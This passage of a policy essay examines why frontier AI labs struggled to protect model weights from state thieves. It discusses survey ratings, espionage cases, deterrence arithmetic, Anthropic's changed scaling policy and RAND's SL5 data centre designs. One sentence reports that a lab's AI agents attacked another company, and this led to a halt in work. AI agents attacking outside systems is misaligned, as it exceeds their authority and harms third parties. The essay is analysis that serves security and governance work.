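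Competition weakens the incentive further, and a lab's spending protects only its own model. Imagine five equally capable labs, each with a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If four of them cut their risk to 2%, the chance is still 17%, compared with just under 10% if all five do so. A sensible thief would also target the least secure lab, so the four labs' efforts would reduce the overall risk by less than these figures suggest. Ladish calls the problem a "tragedy of the commons" and doubts that labs can solve it without the government.

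He also had practical reasons for wanting the government involved. A company normally tests its defences by hiring people to break in, but they are not allowed to plant a spy among the staff or tamper with a supplier's products, as a state would. Employment law also limits how thoroughly a company can screen applicants. But he thinks the best defensive engineers mostly work for technology companies, and hackers have broken into even the NSA and the FBI. He therefore wanted some kind of partnership, though he admitted he had no clear plan for one. Nevo more specifically proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers cannot use.

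Security professionals also tend to judge a company against similar companies. A security chief could look good compared with peers at the "random tech startups" that Situational Awareness mentions and still be nowhere near ready for an attack by a state.

The comparison with the surgeon fails here because a surgeon can trust the generator, which the hospital has bought and tests. Alignment researchers were making plans that needed protection against states, and no lab had built that protection. They could leave that work to others, but they could have asked whether anyone was doing it, as Zabel and Muehlhauser did in 2019. Few of the research agendas listed the protection as an assumption.

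### What $10 million could buy

The best available ratings comparing security with other research come from a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work from a list of 105, and 53 took part. Participants chose the categories they knew about, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

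The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers ranked the areas by "promise", the product of the two average scores, which has a maximum of 25.

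| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 7 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Adversarial robustness to small changes in inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |

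Access control and interface hardening means limiting who can reach the weights and strengthening the tools they use. Key management means looking after the encryption keys, and confidential computing covers hardware such as trusted execution environments. The experts thought all three were about as important as monitoring AI agents but much harder to advance with $10 million. Adversarial robustness, which had for years been the usual meaning of "security" in machine learning, ranked 65th of the 76 areas with enough ratings.

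Only four to seven people rated each of the three protective areas. An average of 4.75 from four people means that three gave a 5 and one gave a 4. The tractability scores for access control and weight security are half a point apart, but the marks behind them total 11 and 13, so the gap would have vanished if one person had given access control a 4 instead of a 2. Most of the respondents who described their background were in machine learning or computer science, and some of those who rated security may never have defended a network. Respondents also disagreed more than usual about data centre security. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

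Someone who thinks the division of labour was sensible would expect the low tractability scores. $10 million pays for ten engineers for two years at $500,000 a year each, whereas RAND calls for about 100 security staff at SL4. A charitable foundation could not secure a frontier lab with that kind of money. On this view, research on monitoring agents would be a better use of it, and companies with billions of dollars should pay for their own security.

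The same scores also support the view that nobody was responsible for solving the problem. The work was too expensive for the foundations that paid for much of AI safety research, and worth more to the public than to the companies that could afford it. The experts had rated it critical but too big for small grants, so the survey team proposed coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million over two to five years, rather than leaving the work to companies.

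The survey's low scores are weak evidence that labs can never keep states out. The experts were asked what $10 million would achieve, and a score of 2.75 is little evidence of what $10 billion would achieve. The high importance scores don't show that labs can keep states out either, because when rating importance the experts were told to imagine that the problem had already been solved.

### When the best spies get in anyway

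Governments have often failed to protect things they badly wanted to protect. Ladish's examples include the F-35 fighter, whose designs and other intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used that access to reach others, and China then built a similar aircraft.

He also described the theft of 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, which stayed secret. China could still identify some CIA officers posing as diplomats because, unlike real diplomats, they were missing from the stolen records.

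A frontier lab may be harder to defend than either. At SL5, RAND wants labs to use only software they wrote themselves or got from an extremely reliable supplier. *Implications of the AI security gap* guesses that a list of all the software a lab's researchers use would be longer than the article.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put this objection to Karnofsky and suggested that if labs can't protect such models, perhaps they should not train them, or should train them inside the NSA. Karnofsky replied that refusing to train is not much of a plan unless everyone in the world agrees to it forever. He added that if the NSA can be secure, a company can probably learn to do what it does, with enormous effort and a lot of good security people. Wiblin also suggested that expensive but inadequate security might give false comfort. Karnofsky thought the opposite was more likely, because a large team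 of experts who kept warning that a model was unsafe would make people less comfortable than they already were.

These replies, and his argument that even a delay of months is worth having, answer the claim that imperfect security is useless. They do not show that security is the best use of a lab's effort, and Karnofsky later became less sure that it was. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, he says that weight security is still extremely important but that he now has a better idea of how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers. He worries that Anthropic's focus on weights, and especially on limiting outgoing data, drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against all kinds of attack.

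He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that the old policy implied would need protection against states. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since it justifies a change he made. But he had argued for weight security for years before that, and he now concedes much of the case against relying on it.

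### Threatening the thief

If labs can't keep states out, governments might deter those states from trying. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked a strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI above every other security project. A government could threaten to respond to theft with sanctions, cyberattacks or sabotage of the thief's data centres. Some strategists go further and want states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if it has stolen nothing, much as nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

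A state that weighs costs against benefits should leave a model alone if

*dC* > *V*,

where *V* is what the model is worth to it, *C* is the cost of the punishment and *d* is the chance that the victim notices the theft and identifies the thief. For a model worth $10 billion, the punishment has to cost more than $12.5 billion if *d* is 80%, and more than $100 billion if *d* is 10%. States may not believe a threat as large as the second one. They may also ignore both if they think the model will decide a war.

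Deterrence therefore needs good security, or at least the ability to detect intruders and preserve evidence about them. Karnofsky suggested in the interview that an international system for monitoring dangerous AI projects could also watch for thefts, and that governments could make the consequences as severe as they liked. Threats would do little to deter a terrorist group with no data centres to lose, but such a group is also easier to keep out.

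### Espionage, races and concentrated power

Better security might even do harm by keeping out spies. Two labs in rival countries may each believe that the other is two months behind, when the real gap is a year and a half. If spies told the leader this, it could spend several months on testing without losing its lead. Spies could also check whether a country was keeping to an agreement on AI. Any plan to deter rivals by threatening their projects requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing, so perfect secrecy would undermine it.

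This is a reasonable argument for letting rivals learn some things, but a weak one for letting them take the weights. During the Cold War, satellites let the Americans and Soviets count each other's missiles without acquiring them. A spy's report that a lab is behind may calm its rivals, but stealing a leading lab's best model eliminates its lead, and with it the time for testing. Espionage can also reveal that a rival is ahead, which is unlikely to encourage patience. Governments that wanted to reassure each other could arrange inspections of computing power while keeping the weights secure.

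The worry about power is harder to answer. If nobody can steal or copy the most capable models, whoever controls them has power that no one else can match. Karnofsky hoped that security would leave "the people with good values" in control of more of the powerful systems. But nobody has a reliable way of picking those people, and security protects whoever controls the models, regardless of their values.

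Ladish raised this problem even though he was arguing for security. He saw a strong case for centralising AI development, because fewer projects would give attackers fewer targets. He was also quite worried that a government might gain exclusive control of one of the most powerful technologies ever, since governments have often abused such power. He wanted systems to keep the government accountable but did not say how they would work.

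Model theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power, because it would usually benefit another state with a capable intelligence service, and ordinary people would gain nothing. The danger of concentrated power is a better reason to decide who may order a secured model to do what, and to have courts, legislators or other outsiders check. Building the data centres without these checks would leave the harder half of the problem unsolved.

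### Who was responsible in 2019, 2023 and 2026

An organisation can care about a problem without owning it. In practice, ownership requires a named person or body that answers for the result, a budget that matches the task, the power to stop work when protection is inadequate, and someone outside who checks. The table applies these tests to the protection of frontier models' weights.

| Test | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
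|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone answer for it? | Nobody for the field as a whole | Security chiefs at some labs | Security chiefs for ordinary attackers; nobody for the most capable states |
| Is the budget sufficient? | No | No, though it was growing fast | Roughly enough for SL3 |
| Can someone stop work? | No known case | Anthropic promised to pause if necessary | OpenAI's committee can halt releases; Anthropic largely dropped its promise |
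| Does an outsider check? | No | No | Occasionally, without routine inspections |

In 2019 the question hardly arose inside the labs. OpenAI made its first security hire the following year, and Anthropic did not exist. Google had a large security department that presumably protected DeepMind's work too. The AI safety field had no equivalent, and Open Philanthropy's search for a single expert had failed. If someone had copied an unreleased model that year, it would have been unclear whose job it was to prevent that.

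By 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI both had heads of security who could be held responsible for failures. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that this promise covered deployment as well as development. On paper this was the strongest form of ownership any lab had offered, but Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had reached the next level.

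Karnofsky says that as the harder requirements came closer, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a company should not be the only judge of whether it must stop work. An outside assessor would have been a better remedy for the pressure than removing the requirement to stop, though it would not have helped with competitors who had made no such promise.

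The security gap in 2026 was mostly in defence against states. Anthropic and OpenAI had security chiefs, teams and money for keeping out criminals, but no lab or government had taken responsibility for keeping out the most capable states. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its new framework, says the company had expected early on to need others' help with some safeguards against states.

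A security standard that excludes some attackers can exclude more than it appears to. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that many outsiders could hack one of the insiders Anthropic had excluded from its standard, so a lab that cannot withstand those insiders cannot withstand the outsiders either. An independent critic noticed this by reading a published policy, whereas a regulator with access to the company's systems could have tested whether such an attack would work.

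A lab can stop work if it has to, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. But by then its agents had attacked another company, and no lab has publicly stopped work because of poor protection alone. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like Anthropic's will lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own.

### Whether an earlier start would have helped

Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen models, but that no model was yet powerful enough for this to be catastrophic. If he was right, the early neglect of security did little direct harm and mainly reduced the time left to prepare.

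Some preparation takes years, however rich a lab is. The SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026 starts with this kind of work, including constructing facilities, buying hardware and building capable organisations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include while a data centre is being built, and that some cannot be added later. US companies that run AI data centres raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The SL5 standard came too late for many buildings that a standard finished in 2022 could have influenced.

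But probably no one could have written a good standard much earlier. In 2019 the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, or about 6 gigabytes at four bytes each. RAND's suggested limit on outgoing data, if set for a one-terabyte model, allows about 50 gigabytes a year, so someone could have copied out all of GPT-2's weights in about six weeks. The limit works only because models later became much larger. Engineers in 2019 also didn't know which chips labs would use or how many, and OpenAI was too small to pay for a fortified data centre.

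Attention alone has not been enough since then either. From 2023 onwards, labs, governments and journalists talked about the theft of model weights, yet at the end of 2026 reviewers rated OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than about SL3. Bigger security teams did not make companies willing to move more slowly than their rivals.

Karnofsky's description of the effort to meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the best evidence that attention does affect where money goes, though perhaps not always for the better. He thinks the published target made the company expand its security team more aggressively, concentrate on protecting weights and build the limits on outgoing data. This is one insider's judgement, and nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without the target. Staff disagreed about whether the target required protection against sophisticated employees, and Karnofsky suspects that Anthropic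 could have met the weaker interpretation without the limits on outgoing data.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, does offer a design for SL5 facilities that run models a lab has already trained. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says people can build such a facility today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, it had considered SL5 not yet achievable.

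RAND's new design does not cover training, so it is not a complete solution. But if the technologies were already proven in 2026, a small team with a reason to start could probably have worked out how to combine them several years sooner. Even the 3 to 15 specialists Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted in 2019 might have drafted such plans, told chipmakers what labs would need, and trained others before the building boom began.

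Putting the plans into practice takes far more money. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilot sites that run finished models. In an emergency, one of these sites could also house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. He wants the United States to develop the tools now and decide later how widely to use them, which would avoid slowing AI development in the meantime. An earlier start would have made that choice available sooner, but a lab would still have had to accept the cost of using the tools, or a government would have had to impose it on every lab.
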